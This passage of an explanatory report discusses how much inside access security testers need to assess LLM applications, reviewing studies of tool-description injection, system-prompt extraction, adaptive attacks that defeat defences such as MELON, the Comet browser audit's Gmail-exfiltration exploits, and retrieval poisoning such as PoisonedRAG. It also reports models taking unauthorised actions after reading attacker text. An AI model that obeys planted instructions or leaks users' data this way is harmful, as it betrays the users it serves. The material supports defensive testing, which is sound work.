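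In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied how much the attacker knew about the system prompt. They simulated five coding assistants from leaked system prompts and tool definitions, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacker could add one tool to the assistant and tried to write a tool description that would make the assistant run a harmful command whatever the user had asked for.

Xie and colleagues tested each assistant on 100 combinations of command and user request. A second model wrote the descriptions, saw how the assistant responded and revised them over up to 20 rounds. In one condition, this model could read the assistant's exact prompt and tool definitions. In another, it could read only related prompts from the web, much like an attacker who finds an outdated copy, and in the third it had neither.

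| Assistant | No prompt | Related public prompts | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Having the system prompt more than tripled the attack's success rate on average, and a related prompt worked as well as the exact one. Without the prompt, the attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time against Cline but almost never against Trae or Windsurf, so a black-box tester would have called Trae safe.

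Xie and colleagues designed their method around reading the system prompt, so removing the prompt may hurt it more than it would hurt a method designed to work without it. The attacker also received the tool definitions, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the prompt. Descriptions developed on the simulations with more training examples worked against the real products about half the time.

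Nasr and colleagues make another comparison as part of a larger study. They chose an attack to suit each of 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success near zero. The attacks assumed access ranging from the model's full weights and gradients to its output alone, and all assumed a large computing budget.

Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of attacks adapted to it. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the figures were 2 and 96 per cent. The defences faced different tests, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

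One of the 12, MELON, depends on a procedure that the attacker isn't supposed to know. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to text hidden in the results. An automated attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time even when given no information about this procedure. When given the full design, it learned to add a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instruction when summarising, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

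People without inside knowledge can also be very effective attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 participants had limited information and feedback. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 per cent. Few clients can hire 500 testers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their human testers details of every defence in the system.

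In experiments from 2026, Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker read the reasoning that the target model writes before it answers. The target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted in 61 of 100 scenarios, compared with 73 when its reasoning was hidden. Using a stronger attacking model had a larger effect, reducing resistance from 73 scenarios to 34 with the reasoning still hidden.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much feedback helps an attacker. Fixed injections against seven agents succeeded on between 0.5 and 4 per cent of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, success rose to between 31 and 95 per cent. Some of that increase must come from having more tries.

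Attackers with more information do not always do better. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), some attackers knew the user's full request and had watched the agent work once, so they could hide their instructions in a file it was likely to read. They did worse than attackers who lacked this information but created a new file. The two groups differed in method as well as knowledge, so the result does not mean that the information was worthless.

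These results suggest that knowing the system prompt helps an attacker most when the attack has to blend in with the application's own text, as a false tool description must, and less when a generic message already works half the time.

### The dispute over secrecy

OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt leakage advises companies not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Attackers can work out many of its rules by using the application, and according to the entry, the real danger is a missing permission check or a password stored in the wrong place. Clients who prefer to keep their prompts private argue that a prompt contains commercial know-how and that disclosing it helps attackers.

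The entry partly supports these clients. In its example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, it describes internal decision rules as information that "should be kept confidential" and adds that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. That follows only if nothing outside the model, such as the payment system, enforces the limit. The entry's own remedy, which is to keep sensitive material out of the prompt, removes most of the contradiction.

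Knowing a limit can help an attacker even when the limit works. If the refund handler sends every refund above €500 to a supervisor, a dishonest customer who knows this can ask for several refunds of €490. Keeping the figure private makes this a little harder, but a few requests are enough to find it. A cap on each customer's total refunds would protect the company better.

Companies also can't count on a prompt staying private. *Eight in Ten* tested 363 models by putting a random 16-character code in each system prompt and ordering the model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 models. The study discarded 17 others and had not yet obtained the code from the remaining 50. More than half of the successful extractions used a language other than English, most often French.

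These models had a short prompt and no product around them, and a filter on their answers might have stopped some of the leaks. Quarkslab's testers never obtained the system prompt they sought, which shows that a determined attempt to extract one can fail. But public collections already contain the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including Cursor and Replit.

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list, which replaces the 2025 entry on prompt leakage with a broader category, hidden context exposure. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the category also covers tool schemas and retrieved policy text, and developers should assume that attackers can discover all of it. The entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical.

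That is close to the clients' second argument, which security vendors also make. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) draws on research by the internet company Akamai into more than 170 assistants. Some that refused direct requests for sensitive data still revealed their tools, limits or knowledge sources, which an attacker could use to prepare a more precise attack. Meiri gives no success rates, and Akamai is preparing to sell a detector for this kind of probing. The results from Xie and colleagues are better evidence that attackers benefit from the prompt, as the clients argue.

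But this is a poor reason to withhold the system prompt from testers, because the more the prompt helps an attacker, the more a test without it understates the risk. In that experiment, testers without the prompt would have estimated the average risk at 20 per cent, while an attacker with an old copy from the web would have succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

The commercial argument is harder to test, because nobody has measured what a prompt is worth to a competitor. A company may have spent months refining its prompt, and a report that quoted it at length could give that work away. But testers under contract are a much smaller audience than the public, and the client can remove some passages before sharing the rest. The travel company could black out the paragraphs on tone and on selling upgrades without weakening the assessment much, as long as the testers still see the rules on refunds,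 other people's bookings and staff codes.

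## What the orchestration code and tool definitions reveal

The tool schemas show what the assistant can do if it ignores its system prompt, and the handlers and orchestration code determine whether anything would stop it. The schemas are as easy to share as the prompt because both are text that the application sends to the model.

### Reading the tool schemas

For each tool, testers note what information it brings into the conversation and what it can change or send out. The booking assistant's schemas, which are invented, as its prompt was, might give them this information.

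| Tool | Parameters the model fills in | What it brings in | What it can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up booking | Booking reference | Names, flights, contact details | Nothing |
| Issue refund | Booking reference, customer number, amount | A confirmation | Cancels the ticket and pays out money |
| Send email | Recipient's address, subject, body | A delivery notice | Any text, to any mailbox |

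Testers then pair every source of text the model reads with every action it can take. The model reads pages that partner hotels can edit, and it can send email to any address. A sentence hidden in a hotel's page could make the assistant look up the customer's booking and email the details to the hotel's owner. Both tools would be working as designed, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

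*ToolFence*, a 2026 proposal for controlling tool calls, describes the same pattern in an office assistant. A user asks the assistant to summarise a Slack conversation, and one of the messages tells the assistant to find a private document in a cloud drive and send it to an outside address. In another example, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and an attacker's message makes it use a different account number. The assistant calls the payment tool as expected, so testers who checked only which tools it called would miss the attack.

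So testers also ask who should choose each parameter's value. The customer can reasonably choose the booking reference, and the cancellation policy should determine the amount. The customer number is suspicious, because the company already knows who has signed in and does not need to get that from the model.

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* recommends trusting a model only as much as the author of the least trusted text it has read. Testers can use this rule to decide which pairs to try first. The person who edits a hotel's page cannot issue refunds on the travel company's website, so a model that has just read that page should not be able to either. The rule still applies later in the conversation, because the assistant's summary of a poisoned page stays in the history and can carry the attacker's instruction into later requests. Testers should therefore plant the instruction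 early and ask for the refund several messages later.

An assessor can map the calls across three tools on one sheet of paper. For larger sets, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions AgentRaft, a program that maps these calls to find where an agent exposes more data than it should.

A map drawn from schemas can still be wrong, because a schema is only a developer's description for the model, and the handler behind it may do more than the description mentions. Some sequences that look suspicious are also legitimate. In another *ToolFence* example, a website sends a login code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a page. This looks like an attack, but many people sign in this way every day.

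### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes an assessment based on a map of this kind. Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can read pages and operate the browser for the user. Its developer, Perplexity, hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to test it before launch. The audit took place in April 2025.

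The team began with a threat model, an analysis of who might attack a system and what they could reach. It separated the product into a zone on the user's computer, which held cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, and a zone on Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carried data between them. An attacker who could influence those tools might be able to take private data from any site where the user was signed in.

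The testers built five working exploits. Each stole email from the user's Gmail account after the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled. In one, the page said its text was split into three fragments, which the assistant had to fetch and combine. The address of the first fragment redirected to Gmail. The assistant collected the user's emails as if they were part of the page and sent them to the attacker's server to be combined with the rest. Another page posed as an abuse check and had the assistant copy out the "verification" text, which was again the user's email.

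The threat model helped the team find the route, but the testers still had to find wording that worked. One exploit included a fake system warning with three words misspelt by accident. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant treated the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, which they could not have predicted from a diagram of the tools.

Trail of Bits credits "close collaboration" with Perplexity but does not report whether the company supplied source code, the system prompt or tool schemas. The testers could have learned about the tools from schemas, from Perplexity's engineers or by using the browser. The write-up also omits success rates and the number of failed attempts. The audit is good evidence that tracing data through tools leads to serious findings, but it can't show how much inside access testers need to do this.

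### Calling a handler without the model

Once testers know the format of a tool call, they no longer need to get the model to make it. OWASP advises them to test tool-call validation separately, by sending crafted calls directly to the layer that controls access.

For the booking assistant, testers sign in to the staging copy as one test customer and write a refund call for another customer's booking. They submit it at the point where the orchestration code would normally receive the model's request. The client's engineers usually have to provide a way to do this, such as a short script. If the handler rejects the call, something outside the model protects the booking. If the handler issues the refund, the only protection was the model not making such calls.

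| | Handler rejects the direct call | Handler carries out the direct call |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses every time in the chat** | Two barriers protect the booking | Only the model's refusal protects it |
| **Model sometimes makes the call** | The handler contains the failure | Customers are exposed |

A black-box team would report the same clean result for both outcomes in the upper row, although in one of them a new attack or a model change could expose every customer.

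Direct calls are also quicker than chat. The handler is ordinary code that normally treats the same call the same way each time, so a single call can reveal a flaw that might take hundreds of chat messages to trigger. Testers can also send the same refund twice, or send values that a model would rarely produce, such as a negative amount. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that one such value got past an early version of ScopeGate, a program that checks tool calls. ScopeGate compared each amount with a maximum, but it let through "not a number", a special value for undefined results, because testing whether that value is greater than the maximum always gives false.

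The main part of that study examined the public code of three toolkits for building LLM applications: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none of them checks whether a call is allowed with the values the model supplies. A schema that requires an account number to be text would still accept an attacker's account number.

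Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model with a fixed output, a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's standard code carried out the request on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, which compared the account with a list the merchant had verified, blocked the identical call. Because the output was fixed, the test did not measure how likely a model is to make such a request.

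A companion experiment measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action after reading an attacker's text. The 12 cheaper models did so in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for the 15 flagship models, and individual models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. A travel company that relies on its model to refuse improper refunds could lose that protection by switching to a cheaper model.

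The idea of testing handlers as if the model were hostile follows from *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, which Brauchler (2024) wrote for NCC Group. Prompt injection can put a language model under an attacker's control, so Brauchler counts it among the potential attackers, even though designers usually trust the components of their own system. On this view, companies should give a model no access that they would refuse an attacker. Testers can check whether a company has followed this advice by sending the handler a hostile call.

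A direct call can overstate a flaw's severity because real attackers have to go through the model. After a direct call succeeds, testers should try the same attack through the chat window, with the guardrails on, to see how easily an outsider could carry it out. They must also submit the call before any permission check in the orchestration code. If they call a payment function that runs after the check, they will report a flaw that no customer could reach.

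The same applies to human approval. NCC Group recommends that users confirm important changes through a control that does not depend on the agent, such as a button on the page. If the booking assistant has such a button, it enforces approval only if a direct refund call fails without the customer's confirmation.

### Following the model's output through the code

Reviewers of ordinary web software trace what users type to the places where it could do damage. In an LLM application, they also trace what the model writes, since an attacker may have influenced it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) catalogues the places where model output can end up.

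Some applications turn the model's output into a database query. In one documented case, an attacker asked a chatbot in plain English for everything in the users table. The model wrote the query, and the software ran it with permission to read every table.

Other applications display the output on a web page. A researcher asked DeepSeek's chatbot to decode a scrambled string and return only the result, which was a small program. The chat page ran the program in the user's browser, where it could read the user's login token.

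The model's output can also be run as a command. A tool for managing Amazon's cloud services passed the model's text to the operating system, so an attacker could hide an instruction in a project file that made a coding assistant add the attacker's command to an otherwise normal request. In all these cases, the model only passed along the attacker's text, and the flaw was in the code that trusted it.

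In the booking assistant, a reviewer would check how the lookup handler inserts the booking reference into its database query and whether the chat page displays the assistant's replies as plain text. The reviewer would also look for a limit on how many times the code can call the model for one request. *When Agents Do Not Stop* is about agents that lack an effective limit and can repeat costly actions indefinitely.

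Mistakes about identity and permission are harder to spot, because the code may contain nothing that looks dangerous. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that looked up orders by number. It gave anyone who supplied a valid number the customer's email address and shipping details, even for several orders at once. The numbers all began with the same three letters and differed only in their six digits, so an attacker could count through them. The lookup was an ordinary database query, but the code didn't check whether the order belonged to the person asking.

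To find missing lines like this, reviewers check, for each handler, whose permission it relies on, where it gets that person's identity, and whether it checks permission before acting. NCC Group recommends that the backend look up the user's identity rather than let the model supply it. The backend should also pass the user's session token, which proves they have signed in, to the function the model calls, so that the function can apply the same checks as the rest of the website. Otherwise, developers must write a separate check for each tool, and any tool they forget is left open.

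### One refund flaw at three levels of access

Suppose the booking assistant's refund handler has a flaw of this kind. It checks that the booking belongs to the customer whose number appears in the call, but the model supplies that number. A refund cancels the ticket and returns the money to the card used to pay for it. An attacker who has seen someone's itinerary, which shows the booking reference and customer number, could cancel that person's trip.

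Testers who have only the chat window can look for the flaw with two test accounts. They sign in as Customer A, give Customer B's number and ask for a refund on B's booking. In this invented example, the assistant refuses 199 times out of 200 and pays once. After confirming in B's account that the ticket is cancelled, the testers can report that the failure occurs, but they can't identify the cause, and they know of only one affected booking. At this success rate, a team that stopped after 100 tries would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

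The refund tool's schema has a parameter called `customer_number`, described as "number of the customer requesting the refund". Testers who read this will immediately suspect that the handler gets the customer's identity from the model. But the schema doesn't prove any of the four claims, because the handler might ignore the number or check it against the signed-in account.

If the client also allows direct calls, the testers can find the cause without reading any code by sending two calls for B's booking while signed in as Customer A. When the call contains A's number, the handler returns a message that the number doesn't match the booking, but it pays when the call contains B's number. The handler must therefore be comparing the number with the booking and not with the signed-in customer. The testers still don't know whether other parts of the system have the same flaw.

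**From the code.** The reviewer opens the handler and finds this:

```python
def issue_refund(args, session):
    booking = find_booking(args["booking_reference"])
    if booking.customer_number != args["customer_number"]:
        return "Customer number does not match this booking"
    return pay_refund(booking, args["amount"])
```

The values in `args` come from the model. The signed-in customer's details are in `session`, which the handler receives but never uses. The check on the third line only tests whether two values supplied by the model belong together, which is easy to miss on a quick reading. Comparing the booking with `session.customer_number` would fix the flaw.

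The code also helps the reviewer judge how widely the flaw applies. The handler has no exception for any fare or type of account, so the flaw affects every refundable booking. A search for other uses of `issue_refund` might show that the company's telephone assistant relies on it too. The reviewer would then open `pay_refund`, because none of the code read so far enforces the €500 limit.

Before recommending the fix, the reviewer should ask why the parameter exists. If travel agents use the assistant to manage their clients' bookings, comparing the booking with the signed-in account would lock them out. The handler would instead have to check whether the signed-in user may act for that customer. The code doesn't contain this business rule, so someone at the company has to supply it.

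| What the testers have | The failure occurs | Cause | Reach | No such flaw after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Shown, once in 200 tries | Unknown | One booking | Weak evidence from failed attacks |
| Schema only | Suspected | Suspected | Unknown | No evidence |
| Schema and direct calls | Shown | Narrowed to the handler's check | The bookings and accounts tried | Good evidence for the calls tried |
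| Code | Predicted, and easy to confirm with a test | The exact line | Every booking and every program that uses the handler | Strong evidence, if no other route leads to a refund |

None of these views shows whether someone has already used the flaw against a customer. For that, the testers need the traces.

### Studies that found flaws by reading code

Most published studies of code in LLM applications look for places where the software executes what the model writes. An early example is *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run programs on someone else's server. The paper's tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that execute code and traces their callers back to a function that an application developer would use. People then check each chain of calls by hand.

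LLMSmith found 51 such chains in 11 toolkits, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. The study reported 20 vulnerabilities, and the developers had confirmed 17 of them.

The researchers next attacked 51 applications that might be using the vulnerable functions, and succeeded against 17. To confirm that an application was executing code, they asked for answers that a model could hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string, which is a long code calculated from the text. The attacks succeeded more often against applications with public source code. But the researchers had chosen those applications because their code called the vulnerable functions, so the difference can't be attributed to access alone.

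LLMSmith can find a chain of functions that an attacker cannot actually use. AgentFuzz, introduced in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by combining code analysis with tests on a running copy of the application. It first finds the dangerous functions in the code. A language model then uses the names of the tools that lead to those functions to write ordinary requests that should cause the application to use the tools.

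AgentFuzz runs each request and observes how far the request gets through the code. If the agent picked the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request. If a condition in the code stopped the request, AgentFuzz works out what value would satisfy the condition and adds it to the request. When a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz adds a harmless command to the request and checks whether the command reaches the function. This is a grey-box technique in the software-testing sense, but it needs the application's code, so a client would have to grant white-box access.

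The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents containing 828 calls to dangerous functions. It found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, taking about two hours for each, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. On the same agents, LLMSmith found 10 real vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

The study puts AgentFuzz's detection rate at 97 per cent, but this counts only vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith found. A manual review of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe gives a better indication of what it missed. Attackers could not influence 78 of them, and effective checks protected another four. The last was a real vulnerability, in which the application stored the attacker's text and executed it only after a second message. If that proportion held for the other calls that AgentFuzz passed, it would have missed about ten vulnerabilities,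 but this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case.

To exploit 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities, the researchers had to get past the model's own resistance or an instruction that developers had added to the prompt to protect the agent. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, used a prompt instruction to reject requests with potential security risks, but a check in the code would have been more reliable.

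*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) searched many more projects. Its tool analyses the code without running the application. It marks the model's output as untrusted, traces it to any of 236 dangerous functions, and uses a language model to discard paths that an attacker couldn't control or that already have adequate checks. In a test on 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. AgentFuzz did badly partly because it often failed to set up and start the applications. A client can largely prevent that problem by giving testers a working staging copy along with the code.

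The researchers then scanned 4,772 open-source projects and reported 101 suspicious paths in 75 of them. Developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five. The status of most of the others is unknown, so 101 is a count of possible vulnerabilities.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, also from 2026, uses a method similar to AgentFuzz's to look for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. It found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

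All of these tools would probably pass the booking assistant's refund handler, because it doesn't execute the model's text or fetch an address found in it. It compares two numbers and makes a payment, as intended.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawAudit, which also covers missing permission checks. The researchers collected 446 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers. They wrote search rules based on the older vulnerabilities and tested them on the 217 most recent. Two standard code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 22 and 14 per cent of those 217 with their usual rules, and 67 and 75 per cent with the agent-specific rules added. The count is generous, because any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the vulnerability counted as a detection.

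The improvement came with many false alarms. On the current version of OpenClaw, each scanner produced about 3,500 warnings or more. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each scanner, and only 3 in each sample were genuine examples of the pattern the rule described. Someone still has to read the warnings, so a client who hands over a scanner's output has not had a code review.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also explain why some permission flaws are hard to find this way. Code that gives the wrong person access to a resource can look exactly like correct code to anyone who doesn't know who should have access. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing similar pieces of code in the same application. If the booking assistant's lookup handler uses the signed-in customer's identity and the refund handler doesn't, the difference is a reason to look more closely. The comparison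 would not help if every handler had the same flaw.

### What the code leaves open

A reviewer can confirm from the code that the refund handler will accept a false customer number, but cannot tell how often the model will supply one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket-selling application whose assistant could fetch any web address, including internal pages for deleting users. They ran five attack scenarios with seven different models, and the results varied substantially between models even though the flawed tool stayed the same. To measure how often the model supplies a false customer number, the reviewer has to run the application with the client's model, prompt and settings.

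The code the client shares may also differ from the code customers use. A company might add a check to fix the refund handler, but control it with a setting that is on in the reviewer's copy and off on the live site. Tools can also change after the review. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) studies cases where a developer approves a tool, its code changes, and the approval carries over to the new version. It recommends tying each approval to a hash of the tool's code and the libraries it depends on, so that any change triggers a new review.

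Testers can use the same method by recording a hash of the code they reviewed and asking the client to compare it with the live version. A match shows the code is the same, but settings stored elsewhere can still differ. Testers also can't see the parts that belong to other companies. Mellafe Zuvic could read the code that Stripe publishes for developers but makes no claim about what checks Stripe's servers might add, and the travel company's reviewer is in the same position with the payment firm.

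If the client agrees, the testers can check whether the refund flaw is present on the live system by repeating the direct call there, using two test accounts and a ticket bought for the test.

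## What retrieval settings and the document index reveal

Testers with access to the document index can also bypass the model and search the index directly. This shows them which passages the search returns before the model writes an answer. From the chat window, they see only the answer, which may draw on several passages or none.

### From document to prompt

Retrieval starts with ingestion, in which the software collects documents and prepares them for the index. Suppose the booking assistant's software copies the company's policies and its partner hotels' pages every night. Testers need a list of these sources and of who can write to each one, because anyone who can edit a source can try to plant text in it. The list should also include the programs that read PDF and Office files, which OWASP treats as ordinary software that an attacker may be able to exploit with a malicious file, regardless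 of how the model behaves.

The software then splits each document into passages, up to a set maximum length. A tester who knows that length can keep a planted instruction within one passage. Otherwise, a boundary may split the instruction, and the search may return only half of it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that this makes published attacks much weaker, and warned that companies that test their systems with those attacks could get a false sense of security. The passages in their main experiments were at most 128 tokens long, or roughly 100 English words.

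Next, an embedding model computes each passage's embedding, also called a vector. Testers need the model's name and version, partly because vectors from different models aren't comparable. If the travel company changes models without recomputing the vectors for its old passages, the search will return the wrong passages without an error message. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing the model and version beside each vector.

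Testers need to know how many passages the search returns, whether it matches keywords as well as vectors, and how it enforces permissions. According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), applications commonly filter passages by labels that show who may read them, keep a separate index for each group of users, or put a gateway in front of the database. Testers look for missing labels in the first design and for documents in the wrong index in the second.

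Some applications add a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the search results. If the search returns ten passages and the software keeps only the re-ranker's top five, a planted passage can appear in the search results but never reach the assistant's model.

Finally, the orchestration code inserts the passages into the prompt, often with details such as source and date. OWASP advises testers to forge these details and check whether the application then trusts the passage more. For example, the booking assistant's prompt might include an instruction to prefer passages marked "official policy". If the mark comes from a field that partner hotels can fill in, any of them can label its own text as official policy.

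### Searching as different users

Suppose the index also holds staff guidance on how much compensation to offer an angry customer. A black-box tester asks about it, and the assistant replies that it can't help. The search may not have returned the guidance, or it may have returned it and the model withheld it because the system prompt says to. In the second case, the guidance is in the model's input, and a successful prompt injection could extract it. The model vendor has also received it, as it would a password in the system prompt.

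To tell these cases apart, OWASP recommends searching the index with different users' credentials and comparing the results with the permissions in the source system. If the search returns a passage that the user is not allowed to read, the application fails the test even if the model does not use the passage.

Testers can check systematically whether searches expose restricted documents if the client gives them a list of documents and permissions. They write a few queries close to the text of each restricted document and run them as a customer, a travel agent and an employee. In an invented example, 40 restricted documents with five queries each give 200 searches as a customer. Six searches return staff guidance, all from one folder that the company restricted after indexing it. The source system has the new permissions, but the index still has the old ones. OWASP warns that testing through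 prompts alone won't catch such failures.

A tester's searches have to pass through the same filter as a customer's. Many applications log in to the database with a single account and filter the results in their own code. A tester who uses that account will see every document, so their results don't show what a customer can reach. The client therefore needs to let testers call the application's own search function with a customer's session.

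*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) calls filters in application code fragile. In its simulation of bugs in such a filter, 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries leaked another team's data, compared with none when the database did the filtering. This rate depends on the bugs simulated, so it does not show how often real filters fail, but it is useful for comparing tests run directly on the index with tests run through chat. At a 0.2 per cent leak rate, testers need about 1,500 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a leak, and a script can easily run that many against an index. Through chat, they would need about 15,000 messages if the assistant revealed a leaked passage only one time in ten.

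Filtering answers is a poor substitute for checking permissions during the search. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that stopped a small model, Qwen3-8B, from repeating short runs of text from retrieved passages. Copying of 20-token stretches fell to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts.

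### Confirming retrieval before testing obedience

An indirect injection works only if the search returns the planted text and the model then follows it. OWASP tells testers to put a test instruction in a document, let the real ingestion process pick it up, and confirm that the search returns it before looking at what the model does.

For the booking assistant, testers could edit a partner hotel's page on the staging copy, using the form the hotel itself uses. They would add a made-up code that appears nowhere else and a harmless instruction to end every answer with a certain phrase. After the nightly ingestion, they would search the index for the code. If the code is missing, ingestion dropped the text and the model was never tested. If the code is there, they would ask realistic customer questions and record for each one whether the search returned the marked passage and whether the assistant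 used the phrase.

The figures below, which are invented, are for two assistants that each answered 50 questions.

| | Search returned the passage | Assistant obeyed | Success seen from outside | Obeyed when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 of 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% |
| Assistant B | 50 of 50 | 4 | 8% | 8% |

Black-box testers would report the same result for both assistants. But A's model follows almost every planted instruction it receives, and its search rarely returns this one. An attacker who reworded the page so that the search returned it for 45 of the 50 questions could expect about 36 successes against A. Rewording would not help against B, because its search already returns the passage for every question.

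Five retrievals are too few to measure reliably how often the model obeys the passage. If it obeys in 4 of the 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 28 to 99 per cent. Once testers know that ingestion works, they can insert the passage into the search results by hand and run more trials.

Planted text often fails because the search doesn't retrieve it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added plain malicious instructions to 11 standard document collections, and the search never returned them for natural questions. The researchers then put a short string, ten tokens by default, in front of the instruction. They chose the string by trial and error, using only the embedding model's public interface, for as little as $0.21 per question. With the string added, the search ranked the text in its top five almost every time on most of the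 collections.

Testing an attack by pasting it straight into the prompt can overestimate or underestimate how often it would succeed in the full application. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven attacks that try to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. A blunt instruction to override the task worked 41 to 46 per cent of the time when placed directly in the model's input. It worked only 12 to 17.5 per cent of the time when it had to get through search and re-ranking first, largely because the extra text made the product description a worse match for the customer's query. Another attack repeated the customer's query, and its success rate rose from 54.5 to 59 per cent with embedding search. These results come from one small model and one product catalogue, so the percentages may not carry over to other applications.

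OWASP also wants testers to plant instructions in documents that don't rank first, since a re-ranker can promote a passage unexpectedly. It also helps to ask the same questions without the planted text, as a control. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. It found that some defences prevented attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. A tester who counts only successful attacks would miss that side effect.

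### Does knowing the retriever help an attacker?

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved passages. The attacker wants the assistant to give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. The attacker can add texts to the collection but can't read it or query the assistant's model.

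Each planted text has two parts. The first is meant to make the search return the text, and the second states the false answer convincingly. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, which does the searching, and uses the question itself as the first part. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses gradients to adjust the first part until its embedding is as close as possible to the question's.

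Zou and colleagues used 100 questions for each of three collections and planted five texts per question. The search returned five passages to the model, Google's PaLM 2. A year later, Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with their own 100 questions (*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025).

| Collection | Texts in the 2024 study | 2024, black box | 2024, white box | 2025, black box | 2025, white box |
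|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.68 million | 97% | 97% | 62% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 5.23 million | 99% | 94% | 81% | 79% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.84 million | 91% | 90% | 81% | 78% |

Success rates fell in the second study, but the gap between the settings stayed at three points or less. White-box access did help with retrieval, raising the attacker's share of retrieved passages on Natural Questions from 96 to 100 per cent. The starting figure left little room for improvement, and Zou and colleagues suspect that the gradient adjustments slightly damaged the meaning of some texts.

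Those shares also show how much the set-up favoured the attacker, because the model often read only planted text. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more correct texts to Natural Questions, success fell to 11 per cent for black box and 15 per cent for white box. Adding still more reduced it to 3 and 5 per cent. Testers who can read the booking assistant's index can use this result to choose their targets. A visa rule that appears in one passage should be much easier to falsify than a baggage rule that appears in twenty.

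Knowing the embedding model matters more when the planted text is an instruction unrelated to the customer's question. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, putting the question in front of the instruction, as the black-box version of PoisonedRAG does, got the instruction into the top five results only about 20 per cent of the time on one difficult collection. Their tuned strings did far better, but a string tuned on a small Qwen embedding model worked only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's. An attacker can partly overcome this by tuning on several models at once. Hu and colleagues used three, and retrievers not used in the tuning still returned the text almost every time.

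Keeping the retriever secret therefore gives a client little security against planted false facts, and testers can make a realistic attempt without the retriever's parameters. The small gap between the two simulated attackers does not justify withholding the index, because neither could read the documents and so the experiment did not measure the value of index access. The researchers could see which passages the search returned, and they needed this to tell whether an attack failed because the planted passage was not retrieved or because it was retrieved but did not change the model's answer.

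### Deleted documents and cached answers

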